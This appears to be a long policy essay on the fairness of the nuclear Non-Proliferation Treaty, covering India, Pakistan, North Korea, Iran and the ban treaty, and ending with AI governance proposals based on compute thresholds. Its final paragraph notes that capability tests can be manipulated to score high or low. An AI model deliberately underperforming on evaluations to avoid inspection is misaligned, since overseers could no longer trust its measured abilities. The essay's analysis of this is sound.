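Democracies often claim to be safer custodians of nuclear weapons. The political scientist Pratap Bhanu Mehta argued that India met the criteria of a "responsible" nuclear power because it was a democracy that did not spread the technology. Bass accepts that voters and legislatures can restrain leaders from starting wars. But he thinks nuclear weapons remove much of this advantage, because a government that fears losing its missiles must decide quickly whether to launch, so even a democracy tends to leave that decision to a powerful executive.

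The NPT cannot be defended as a test of reliability, since Mao's China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state and Sweden did not. Gusterson and Biswas therefore have a stronger case against how governments discuss and enforce the treaty than against its wording. Tannenwald gives the example that non-nuclear states see India and Israel treated favourably outside the treaty, while Iran, a member, is treated harshly for attempting more or less what they did.

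The best reply on behalf of the ban makes no assumption about who is trustworthy. With $n$ nuclear-armed states, the number of pairs that could end up in a nuclear confrontation is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Five nuclear-armed states form 10 pairs, today's nine form 36, and the 25 that Kennedy feared would form 300. Most of those pairs would never quarrel, but crises would be harder to manage with more nuclear-armed states, even if every government were equally careful. This is also an argument against the nine existing arsenals.

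### Procedure, burdens and outcomes

Tannenwald defines justice as an equitable distribution of benefits and burdens, and fairness as a lack of bias, so that similar cases are treated alike. She sorts complaints about the NPT into procedural and distributive ones. The procedural complaints are about the rules for inspection, enforcement and compliance. The distributive complaints are about unequal access to security and technology and unequal rewards for sacrifice, and they can be divided further into complaints about what states must do and complaints about how well off they end up.

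The treaty does badly on procedural fairness. The IAEA checks that non-nuclear-weapon states are keeping their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the Security Council can enforce it. No institution monitors or enforces disarmament, and the nuclear powers have rejected proposals for one. The five accept inspections voluntarily, and inspectors see only a tiny fraction of their facilities. Tannenwald contrasts this with the chemical and biological weapons treaties, which ban the weapons for every party. A defender can reasonably say that there is little point in inspecting a known arsenal to confirm that no bomb exists, but that doesn't explain why nobody monitors the disarmament commitment in Article VI.

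The five nuclear-weapon states mainly gave up the freedom to hand their weapons to others, which they seldom wanted to do. The other members gave up more, though the sacrifice was small for those with no interest in a bomb.

The burdens can also be unequal among states without nuclear weapons. In 2013 the United States and South Korea failed to agree on whether South Korea could enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. Japan, also an American ally, was already doing both. Hahm Chaibong, who headed a research institute in Seoul, called the refusal "just unfair". The cases differed, since South Korea borders nuclear-armed North Korea and Washington worried about the precedent. But the treaty gives South Korea and Japan the same rights, and the unequal treatment came from American policy.

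**Outcomes.** The treaty has two legal classes, but its members have three levels of security. Some have their own nuclear weapons, and some have a nuclear-armed protector. The rest, in Tannenwald's words, must put their faith in "norms, law, and morality". A state with no protector has the same duties as Belgium, which has one, but gets less in return. Still, the treaty does best when judged by outcomes, because a state without protection probably gains a good deal if its neighbours also go without nuclear weapons.

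### Consent under pressure

One answer to all these complaints is that the members signed. *Durable Institution under Fire?* cites the political scientist Cecilia Albin, whose account of justice includes an obligation to honour "freely negotiated agreements", but it is hard to decide which agreements were negotiated freely. Under international law, a treaty is void if a state signed it under an unlawful threat of force, but generally not if the state signed under economic pressure. Japan's ratification is therefore binding, despite hints that it might lose its nuclear supplies if it did not ratify.

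The kind of pressure matters morally. Refusing to sell reactors to a country that stays outside the treaty is close to setting an ordinary condition of sale, but threatening to cut off fuel that a country's power stations already depend on leaves it much less choice.

Defenders can argue that members accepted the arrangement, since they later stayed in the treaty and agreed to make it permanent. The philosopher David Hume answered this kind of argument by writing that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying if he could leave only by leaping into the sea. Hume's comparison fits a state that would lose its nuclear fuel supply and its alliance by withdrawing. It fits much less well for the many members that never wanted a bomb and valued their neighbours' promises not to build one.

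Consent to the treaty also does not make it fair. A tenant who signs an unfair lease may owe the rent, but the lease is still unfair. And consent cannot justify the rule to India, Pakistan or Israel, which never signed the treaty. The case for the rule that can be made to them depends entirely on whether it makes the world safer.

### Is safety enough?

Christopher Ford, the American official who defended the narrow reading of Article VI, wrote that an "unfair" outcome that prevents nuclear horrors "is a perfectly good solution", as quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Is "It's Not Fair" a Childish Response to Being Denied Nuclear Weapons?* He considers non-proliferation legitimate even if complete disarmament proves impossible.

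Whether this argument persuades the excluded states depends on the alternative they have in mind. They are probably safer than they would be in a world with 25 nuclear-armed states. They might be safer still in a world with none, but Nye replies that such a world isn't available, because someone could cheat. A third possibility is that the same five states keep far fewer weapons, under tighter control. No state would then have to trust a rival's claim to have scrapped its last bomb. The safety argument is therefore a much better reason to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons than to let the five keep their present arsenals.

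Nye's point about third parties also applies to existing arsenals. If other countries may reject the risks of an Iranian bomb, they may ask why they should accept the risks of Russian or American ones. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called it an "unworkable notion" that it is wrong for some countries to pursue such weapons but acceptable for others to rely on them for security (quoted in CounterPunch, 2004). Bass agrees that much of the case against new arsenals also implies a duty to work towards removing the old ones.

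Nye can answer that existing weapons are a different problem, because getting rid of them too quickly might tempt an aggressor. This is plausible for the last few hundred warheads but much less so for the thousands that Russia and the United States have. His condition also requires reductions only "as political conditions permit", and the treaty leaves the five to decide when that is.

A rule that makes most states safer can still leave a particular state worse off. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet weapons on its territory in exchange for promises about its security, which Russia later broke. Many people concluded that Ukraine should have kept the weapons. Nye replied that they were not ready for Ukraine to use, and that converting them would have taken time and might have led Russia to intervene sooner. He calls the conversion period a "valley of vulnerability". He may be right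 about Ukraine, but his argument depends on the details of that case, so it doesn't show that every excluded state is better off without a bomb. The general benefit to the world does little to compensate a state that is worse off.

### What a broken promise changes

Hisham Badr, an Egyptian ambassador, said people in the Middle East felt they had been "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". The non-nuclear states might seem to owe nothing further if they made those concessions in exchange for disarmament and the five nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed.

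But the non-nuclear states also made their promises to one another. Sweden's promise not to build a bomb protects Finland and Norway, which have no nuclear weapons to give up. An American failure to disarm can't release Sweden from what it owes Finland. And if a new bomb wrongs other countries by endangering them, as Nye believes, the duty not to build one never depended entirely on a promise. Egypt's position is harder because Israel, its nuclear-armed neighbour, promised it nothing under the treaty, but Egypt still has obligations to Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

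The broken promise does justify a response short of building a bomb. A Brazilian delegate told a treaty meeting in 2013 that members should "shun attempts to further increase the imbalance" between the rights and obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states. It seems proportionate for a state to keep its original undertaking but refuse stricter inspections or new limits on its civil nuclear industry until the five do more.

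Conservative critics call such complaints a cynical cover for governments that want nuclear weapons. Tannenwald answers that states with no interest in a bomb regularly make the same complaints. But the stronger these states' reasons for keeping their own promise whatever the five do, the less credibly they can threaten to break it when the five break theirs.

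## Did exclusion drive states to defy or leave the treaty?

Very few governments have broken with the treaty, whatever they think of its separate rules for nuclear and non-nuclear states. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. India, Pakistan and Israel built their weapons without ever joining, and Iran, still a member, has kept inspectors away from most of its nuclear sites since June 2025. Indian and Iranian politicians have both complained that the treaty is discriminatory, but that may not be why their governments acted as they did.

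A public complaint is weak evidence of motive, because a government that wants a bomb for its own safety will find discrimination a more respectable subject. Suppose that 95 percent of governments driven by resentment would complain about inequality, and so would 80 percent of those driven by fear of an enemy. Hearing the complaint then multiplies the odds that resentment is the real motive by only

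$$\frac{0.95}{0.80} \approx 1.19$$

The timing of a government's decision helps show whether exclusion drove it. The treaty has divided states into two classes since 1968, so the inequality alone can't explain why a government acted in one year rather than another, or why India tested a bomb and Mexico didn't. A lost war or a newly armed neighbour can explain such differences. Resentment may still matter if something intensified it shortly before the government acted, as happened in India.

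### India's two rounds of tests

China beat India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later. Soon after that test, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri let Indian scientists study an underground nuclear explosion. The treaty did not open for signature until more than three years later, so this early work can't have been a protest against it.

India also complained early. In the mid-1960s its delegate in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, called the planned treaty a means to "disarm the unarmed". *Nuclear consensus remains elusive* (2026), a column in the Indian newspaper Tribune, still quoted the phrase.

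On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and described the test as peaceful. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, ended its nuclear cooperation with India. In 1978 the US Congress barred nuclear exports to any state, other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, that did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. India did not test again until 1998, although its legal status under the treaty stayed the same throughout those 24 years.

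In the mid-1990s the inequality became harder for India to accept. The parties made the NPT permanent in 1995, which ended any hope that its two classes of states would lapse. The 1996 test ban would have stopped India from testing after the five had already carried out about 2,000 explosions. The ban also could not come into force without India's ratification, which Delhi took as pressure, and India refused to sign. The case that grievance influenced India is strongest here, though India also had a security concern, because it feared being left with an untested deterrent.

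India tested again in May 1998, two months after a government led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party took office. An earlier government had prepared a test in 1995 but drew back when American satellites spotted the work, so domestic politics mattered too. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee explained the 1998 tests in a letter to President Clinton, which soon leaked. He cited "an overt nuclear weapon state on our borders", meaning China, and China's help to Pakistan.

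Jaswant Singh wrote his essay on "nuclear apartheid" for the public, a few months after Vajpayee wrote privately to President Clinton, whose sanctions India faced. Vajpayee was also trying to persuade his reader, but he put security first.

### From sanctions to an exemption

The United States first responded to India's nuclear tests by cutting off most aid, arms sales and government credit to the country and opposing World Bank loans. In June 1998 the UN Security Council condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests and noted that neither country could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

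The United States began to ease its sanctions before the end of the year and lifted nearly all the rest in September 2001, when it wanted support for its war in Afghanistan.

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan for civil nuclear trade. Their statement called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" that should get the same benefits as other such states, but avoided the term "nuclear-weapon state". In return India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to the IAEA, tighten its export controls and continue its moratorium on tests. Under the 2006 separation plan, India chose which 14 of its 22 power reactors would come under safeguards.

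The trade also needed the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus and then had 45 members. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and a few others held out for stricter conditions, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested again. The group granted the exemption on 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying and a new Indian statement on its testing moratorium. India got most of the practical benefits of being a recognized nuclear-weapon state without any of the legal ones.

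| | The recognized five | India since 2008 | Other NPT members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Joined the treaty with them | No treaty obliges it to give them up | Have promised not to acquire them |
| IAEA inspections | Voluntary | Only at facilities India lists as civilian | Cover all nuclear material |
| Foreign reactors and fuel | Can buy them | Can buy them | Can buy them |
| Changing the NPT | Each has a veto | No say | One vote each |
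| Nuclear Suppliers Group | All five belong | Still outside | Some belong |

Critics worried that the exemption would help India's weapons programme even if all the imported uranium went to civilian reactors. Suppose India mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its civilian reactors use 350, leaving 50 for weapons. If imports then supply 200 of those 350 tonnes, India can use up to 250 tonnes of its own uranium for weapons. India doesn't seem to have used much of the freed uranium this way. Its arsenal grew from perhaps 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180 in 2025, far more slowly than its uranium supply would have allowed.

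Defenders of the deal could also point out that it brought more reactors under inspection and gave India something to lose if it tested again, which it has not done since 1998. But India was now getting the same goods as NPT members on easier terms. Other governments could conclude that a state strong enough to outlast the sanctions might eventually escape most of the disadvantages of exclusion, as India did ten years after its 1998 tests.

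Pakistan asked Washington for an agreement like India's and didn't get one. India offered a huge market and a counterweight to China, and had mostly not shared its nuclear technology with other countries. India therefore got its exemption more because it was useful to the United States than because it had defied the treaty.

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016 and still wants to join, but China objects, and a single objection can block entry. Patrika's *Nuclear suppliers group News in Hindi* says China continues to obstruct India's entry although many members have agreed to it. Slovakia repeated its "constructive approach" to Indian membership during Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit in June 2026, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach*. India can already buy what the group controls, so it must value something else about membership.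 Joining would give it a say in the rules and the power to keep Pakistan out. It would also give India some of the recognition that the NPT denies it, which suggests that India did want status, even if that didn't cause its nuclear tests.

### Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Pakistan is the clearest case of a state that armed itself for security. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gathered its scientists in January 1972 to discuss a bomb, a few weeks after Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in a war with India. In the 1980s Pakistan repeatedly offered to join the NPT if India would, so it was evidently willing to accept the lesser status if India did too. It tested on 28 May 1998, 17 days after India began its tests.

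Israel began its nuclear programme in the 1950s, with French help and facing hostile neighbours, long before the treaty existed, so resentment at being excluded did not drive it to build a bomb. It has never asked for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state and does not admit to having the weapons. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir apparently reached an understanding that Israel would not publicly acknowledge its weapons and the United States would stop pressing it to sign the treaty. American tolerance of Israel's weapons has added to resentment in Egypt and Iran.

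North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, when it hoped to get Soviet power reactors. Inspectors who arrived in 1992 found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. When the IAEA demanded to see two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would withdraw, then suspended the announcement one day before the three-month notice period ended. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme, but the deal collapsed in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of a secret effort to enrich uranium.

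On 10 January 2003 North Korea revived its old notice of withdrawal from the treaty and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It blamed American hostility and accused the IAEA of serving Washington. It also said that it did not intend to build nuclear weapons at that stage, but it tested one in October 2006.

Fear of the United States is a plausible motive for North Korea's withdrawal, since President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" a year before it left and was preparing to invade Iraq, another member of that axis. The treaty's inequality explains much less, since North Korea had already broken its safeguards agreement before it tried to leave, and its leaders bargained for reactors, fuel oil and security promises rather than for equal rights under the NPT. Its exit exposed a flaw in Article X, the treaty's withdrawal clause, because a state can acquire nuclear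 know-how as a member and then leave with it.

### Two states that gave weapons up

South Africa and Ukraine went in the other direction, although the treaty offered both only the lesser status.

South Africa dismantled its six bombs between 1989 and 1991, when it joined the treaty. The threat it had built them for was fading as Cuban troops left Angola, Namibia became independent, and the Soviet Union lost interest in southern Africa. President F. W. de Klerk also wanted to end his country's isolation. Some observers suspect that his government did not want to leave a bomb to a future black-led government. None of these reasons concerned whether the five were disarming. Scheinman (2021) counts the same number of nuclear-armed states as thirty years earlier, because South Africa left the group and North Korea joined it.

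When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine. Moscow kept the codes needed to launch the missiles, so the Tribune column overstates Ukraine's position when it calls the country a de facto nuclear-weapon state. The treaty's 1967 cut-off date did not help Ukraine claim nuclear status either. Some Ukrainian politicians claimed a share of the Soviet inheritance, including the weapons, but the other powers treated Russia as the only Soviet successor entitled to nuclear status.

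Ukraine joined the NPT in December 1994. In exchange it received money, reactor fuel and the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders but did not promise to defend them. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

Ukraine has stayed in the treaty anyway. Its experience may do more damage elsewhere, since a government considering disarmament will ask whether it can trust promises from the five nuclear-weapon states. That worry is about security, but it is closely tied to the treaty's inequality, because a state without a deterrent depends on promises from states that have one.

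### Iran inside the treaty

Iran signed the treaty on the day it opened and ratified it in 1970. Iran had a poor nuclear record long before it was bombed. In 2002 an exile group revealed secret nuclear sites there, and on 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The board cited Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities, according to the IAEA's report on Iran of 13 November 2026.

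Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June. Both attacked again in a war that began on 28 February 2026. According to Flatoff and Kimball, Iran complained at the 2026 Review Conference that two nuclear-armed states had attacked the safeguarded facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had already said that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violated international law and the agency's statute. A member that has broken its safeguards agreement can still have a justified complaint about being bombed.

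During the first war, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Al-Manar, the television channel of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, reported that 221 of the 223 members present voted in favour. The conditions for resuming cooperation included respect for Iran's sovereignty, safety for its facilities and scientists, and recognition of its right to enrich uranium. The first two suggest that Iran was reacting to being attacked. The third is a claim to equal treatment, but it concerns Iran's rights as a non-nuclear-weapon state, not the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states.

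Iran's president signed the law in July 2025, but the IAEA replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards obligations while it remains a party to the treaty. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections. On 20 November, the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

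A year later, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) describes another plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has not let anyone inspect. The board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first such referral in twenty years.

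The main worry is the uranium that Iran had already enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA put the stock at about 440 kilograms before the first attacks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, and the agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb:

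$$\frac{440 \times 0.60}{25} \approx 10.6$$

The stock could therefore yield about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, which would require working centrifuges. Nobody outside Iran has verified where it is. The IAEA says it cannot rule out diversion to weapons, which does not mean that diversion has happened. In October, Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair its damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based Arabic newspaper.

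Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the treaty. They have registered ten proposals for withdrawal, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. In October 2026 a member of parliament's governing board said that withdrawal was on the agenda, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* In November a senior lawmaker called it a "serious national demand" in *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. One of his colleagues claimed that crowds used to chant that nuclear energy was their right and now chanted the same about nuclear warheads.

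But Iran had not given notice under Article X by late November. Its foreign ministry said that the leadership had not decided to withdraw and that Iran was meeting its obligations while it remained a member, according to the Russian news site Vestnik Kavkaza. The IAEA disputes that Iran is meeting its obligations. Iran also says that its policy against building a bomb is unchanged. President Masoud Pezeshkian had based that policy on a religious decree by Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, but Khamenei died in the opening strikes of the 2026 war.

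The attacks explain this sequence far better than the treaty's division of states into two classes. Iran accepted the lesser status in 1970 and could hardly call it an "extraordinary event" under Article X half a century later, but bombing fits that description much more easily. Iran also raised its enrichment in response to particular events. A 2015 agreement had limited it to 3.67 percent. President Trump abandoned the agreement in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60 percent in 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel.

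Iran also has reasons to keep threatening to leave the treaty without doing so. If it withdrew, it could no longer bargain with the threat and might invite another attack. Remaining a member while refusing inspections leaves its enemies unsure what it has. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has said that inspectors may return to the damaged sites only after the war ends for good and Iran's other conditions are met.

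### The ban treaty

States that resent the inequality but don't want a bomb have instead sought to ban nuclear weapons. On 7 July 2017, 122 of them voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. None of the nuclear-armed states took part.

The TPNW bans the possession, testing, use and threatened use of nuclear weapons for all its parties. Its cut-off date works in the opposite way from the NPT's, by placing extra duties on states that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017. Such a state can disarm before joining and let inspectors confirm it, or join at once, take its weapons out of service and destroy them by a deadline. The parties later set that deadline at ten years, with a possible extension.

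The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force on 22 January 2021. When its first Review Conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they make up just over half of the world's states, but the number of parties is well below the 122 states that voted for the text in 2017. No NATO member has signed. Sweden voted for the text, decided in 2019 not to sign it and has since joined NATO, so its interest in a nuclear-armed protector outweighed its dislike of nuclear weapons.

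On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. They argued that the ban ignored the security conditions that made deterrence necessary and offered no answer to North Korea. In 2018 all five recognized states said in a joint statement that the ban contradicted the NPT, could undermine it and would not eliminate any weapons. They also denied that the ban could create customary law binding on them.

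The objection about deterrence is serious, because if only law-abiding states disarmed, an aggressor that kept its weapons could threaten them. The TPNW also has little detail on how inspectors would verify that a large nuclear power had destroyed all its weapons. But the objection that the ban removes no warheads applies to the older forums too. Egeland (2017), in *The Road to Prohibition*, points out that no warhead has ever been dismantled as a direct result of multilateral negotiations. American and Russian cuts came from bilateral treaties and unilateral decisions.

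The TPNW's text also does not appear to conflict with the NPT. Its parties keep their existing safeguards and remain non-nuclear-weapon states. At the 2026 conference, they described the TPNW as a complement to the NPT, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. No government has used the TPNW as an excuse for leaving the NPT, though one could try.

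The United States has nevertheless worked to discredit the ban treaty. In 2020 it wrote to governments that had ratified it and urged them to withdraw. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* tested how such arguments affect the American public in a survey experiment with 1,219 people. The government's arguments about security and the ban treaty's design increased opposition to the ban the most, but they had little effect on people's general opposition to nuclear arms.

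South Africa, which once built a bomb in secret, presided over the 2026 conference, and its delegate, Xolisa Mabhongo, argued that nobody could credibly expect states to keep nuclear weapons forever without ever using them. Ireland, Mexico and Austria have been among the loudest critics of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, and none of the three is anywhere near building a bomb. If resentment were a strong cause of proliferation, we would expect states like these to be seeking nuclear weapons.

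### Would disarmament by the five make others cooperate?

Resentment could still weaken the treaty without producing new bombs, by making other states less willing to help enforce it. *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf 2012) examined the arguments for and against this "linkage" between disarmament by the nuclear powers and cooperation by other states.

The Belfer Center policy brief *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* distinguishes two possible links between nuclear-weapon states' conduct and proliferation. In a direct link, what a nuclear-weapon state does with its own weapons leads another state to seek them. In an indirect link, governments that feel cheated refuse to support inspections or sanctions, which makes it easier for some other state to get a bomb. Critics reply that there is no link, or that disarmament could encourage proliferation because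 American cuts might frighten allies such as Japan or South Korea into wanting their own deterrent.

Knopf groups the possible causes under five headings:

- **Security.** A government may fear one of the five directly. Indian leaders, as he notes, often cite China's bomb.
- **Institutions.** Disarmament can be something to trade when members bargain over tighter rules.
- **Norms.** What the five do with their weapons can affect whether other governments think it acceptable to have them.
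- **Domestic politics.** Opponents of a bomb may find it easier to win the argument at home if the five are disarming.
- **Psychology.** People who feel unfairly treated may refuse to cooperate even when refusing hurts them.

He thinks the strongest reason to expect a link between disarmament and support for non-proliferation is unfairness, which influences states through norms and psychology. Non-nuclear states are repeatedly asked to accept stricter inspections and limits on enrichment, while the five have not kept their own promises on disarmament. Some may then withhold help with non-proliferation, even though they would be worse off if another state got the bomb. Overall, he expects signs of real commitment to disarmament to increase support for non-proliferation, but only modestly.

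Knopf reached this conclusion by comparing arguments rather than measuring what governments did. He reasons that since "no linkage" won't hold in every case, some linkage probably exists. That is true, but it gives little indication of how much linkage there is. In his example of India and China, the link is fear. A weaker China would have reassured India, but a Chinese promise to negotiate under Article VI might not have.

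Gartzke and Kroenig complained that few scholars had examined how the policies of other states and institutions affect the spread of the bomb, despite a huge literature on why governments want it. In *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, Kroenig (2016) then found no evidence that the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 was related to whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. He also found no relationship with exports of sensitive nuclear technology or with votes on non-proliferation in the Security Council.

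This is strong evidence against American cuts alone producing a large change in behaviour, but weaker evidence against a modest one. The American arsenal has only one size in any year, so thousands of observations of individual countries share just 67 yearly values. The arsenal mostly grew until 1967 and then shrank over a long period, while much else in the world was changing too, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Only nine other states acquired a bomb in that period, which is very few cases for detecting a small effect. Cuts could also have encouraged restraint in some countries but alarmed allies, leaving no visible net effect.

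The two studies also focus on different aspects of disarmament. Knopf argues that non-nuclear states care less about the number of warheads than about whether the five intend to keep them forever. American ratification of the test ban might therefore matter more to them than scrapping a thousand old bombs. Kroenig got the same result with other measures of American nuclear weapons, but intentions are hard to quantify. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that favours disarmament, argues that the treaty's legitimacy rests largely on the disarmament bargain. That may accurately describe what many members believe, but it doesn't show that they would act differently if the bargain were kept.

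The best test of the indirect link may be the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the IAEA wider access to a country's nuclear industry. Brazil refuses to sign it, and said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Egypt also refuses, but mainly because of Israel. But more than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, many while the five were neglecting the disarmament promises they made in 2000 and 2010.

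Results were also mixed in 2010. President Obama had committed himself to a world without nuclear weapons and signed New START that April. In May the Review Conference agreed on a final document. In June the Security Council tightened sanctions on Iran with Russian and Chinese votes, but Brazil and Turkey, two non-nuclear-weapon states, voted against them.

Among America's allies, security seems to matter more than fairness. In a survey of foreign-policy elites in sixteen European NATO countries, support for acquiring nuclear weapons rose modestly when respondents read that the United States might abandon allies that did not spend more on defence, and rose further when they read of an unconditional loss of American commitment. Knopf's research on security guarantees found that allies judge the guarantees more by their relationship and defence cooperation with Washington than by the size of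 the American arsenal. The United States could therefore probably make deep cuts to its arsenal without alarming its allies, if it consulted them first. Such cuts might persuade Brazil to accept stricter inspections, but they would give Pakistan little reason to disarm while India kept its nuclear weapons.

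## What would an AI version of the 1967 cut-off look like?

None of the main proposals for an international AI agreement uses a fixed cut-off date like the NPT's to close its list of privileged states, but several borrow other parts of the nuclear regime. Some would give the leading states more power over the rules, and others would hold them to looser rules.

### Proposals modelled on the nuclear regime

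*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five international security arrangements and suggests that a broad AI agreement could preserve "permanent seats or extra decision-making power" for the nations that lead in AI. The closest precedent of the five is the IAEA's board, where states with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the 35 seats and the agency's members elect the other 22. Japan and Canada regularly hold advanced-technology seats although neither has a bomb, so a state can earn this privilege at any time and without doing anything dangerous.

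The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. No party could train a new model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor any run above $10^{22}$. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use.

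These limits would bind the United States and China as much as Bolivia. But the United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement and could later admit others.

The draft would also give a less obvious advantage to whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Companies could keep using their existing models, including any trained above the new limit, and could train them further with up to $10^{23}$ FLOP, but nobody could train a new model above the limit from scratch. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and would already be over the limit. This proposal comes closest of all to the 1967 cut-off, but it divides models rather than states.

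In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on fear of sabotage rather than a legal limit to restrain the superpowers. They expect that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, perhaps with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Their non-proliferation measures, such as tracking chips and guarding the files that contain trained models, target terrorists and "small pariah states". Like the NPT, this approach has one set of restraints for the strong and another for the weak. A country like Brazil is neither a superpower nor a pariah, so it fits neither group.

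The closest match to the NPT's politics is a June 2026 proposal by the historian Niall Ferguson. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) urged the United States and China to use their "duopoly" to set up a non-proliferation regime for models like Mythos, which the American company Anthropic had announced that April. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Ferguson also wants an arms control agreement between the two powers, but he doesn't say what either would have to give up.

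Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, took the opposite approach that year in the magazine Persuasion, calling for an international ban on superintelligence that would also bind the United States. He thinks no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself", building it. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), combined principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention in a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

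*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes a body like the IAEA that would check AI through tamper-resistant features built into the chips. No single government could switch off another country's chips, because several parties would have to authorize it. The leading AI powers would therefore face the same checks as everyone else, although their companies would still design the chips.

A rule can also favour states that lead in only one part of the industry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chip-producing countries, such as the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, agree on production quotas. China, the second AI power, isn't among the examples.

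The closest thing to a real allocation of computing power among states was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the American government issued on its own in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into tiers and capped how much computing power companies could send to many of them. The government withdrew it that May, which it could do without consulting anyone. The rule sorted countries by whether Washington saw them as friends or rivals, rather than by a test that any state could pass.

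### Finding a substitute for the explosion

The 1967 cut-off relied on a nuclear explosion, which outsiders could usually detect and which a state either had or hadn't carried out. AI development has no comparable event, so a treaty would need some other evidence that a state belonged among the leaders.

Compute is the easiest criterion to measure. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. But DeepSeek-R1, whose makers claimed that it rivalled the leading American models, was trained with less than half of that. A cut-off at that level would have excluded China if its claim had rested on R1.

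The mismatch would get worse every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually. A capability that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today would then take, four years later,

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^4} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{23}$$

A latecomer could become as capable as the recognized powers without doing what had qualified them. A treaty could instead base recognition on the chips each country has. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in AI computing clusters, and China about 15 percent. Only the United States would qualify under a 20 percent minimum, and a 10 percent minimum would add only China, but neither threshold corresponds to any level of danger.

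Measured capability is closer to what people fear. Al Ramiah and colleagues object that tests of dangerous abilities miss any danger the testers haven't thought of. They would use broader capability tests only to adjust a compute limit when models begin to need less computing for the same performance. Results also depend on how hard the testers try and on whether the developer wants the model to do well. A government seeking recognition would want a high score, and one trying to avoid inspectors would want a low one. Either could manipulate its score much more easily than it could fake or hide a nuclear explosion.

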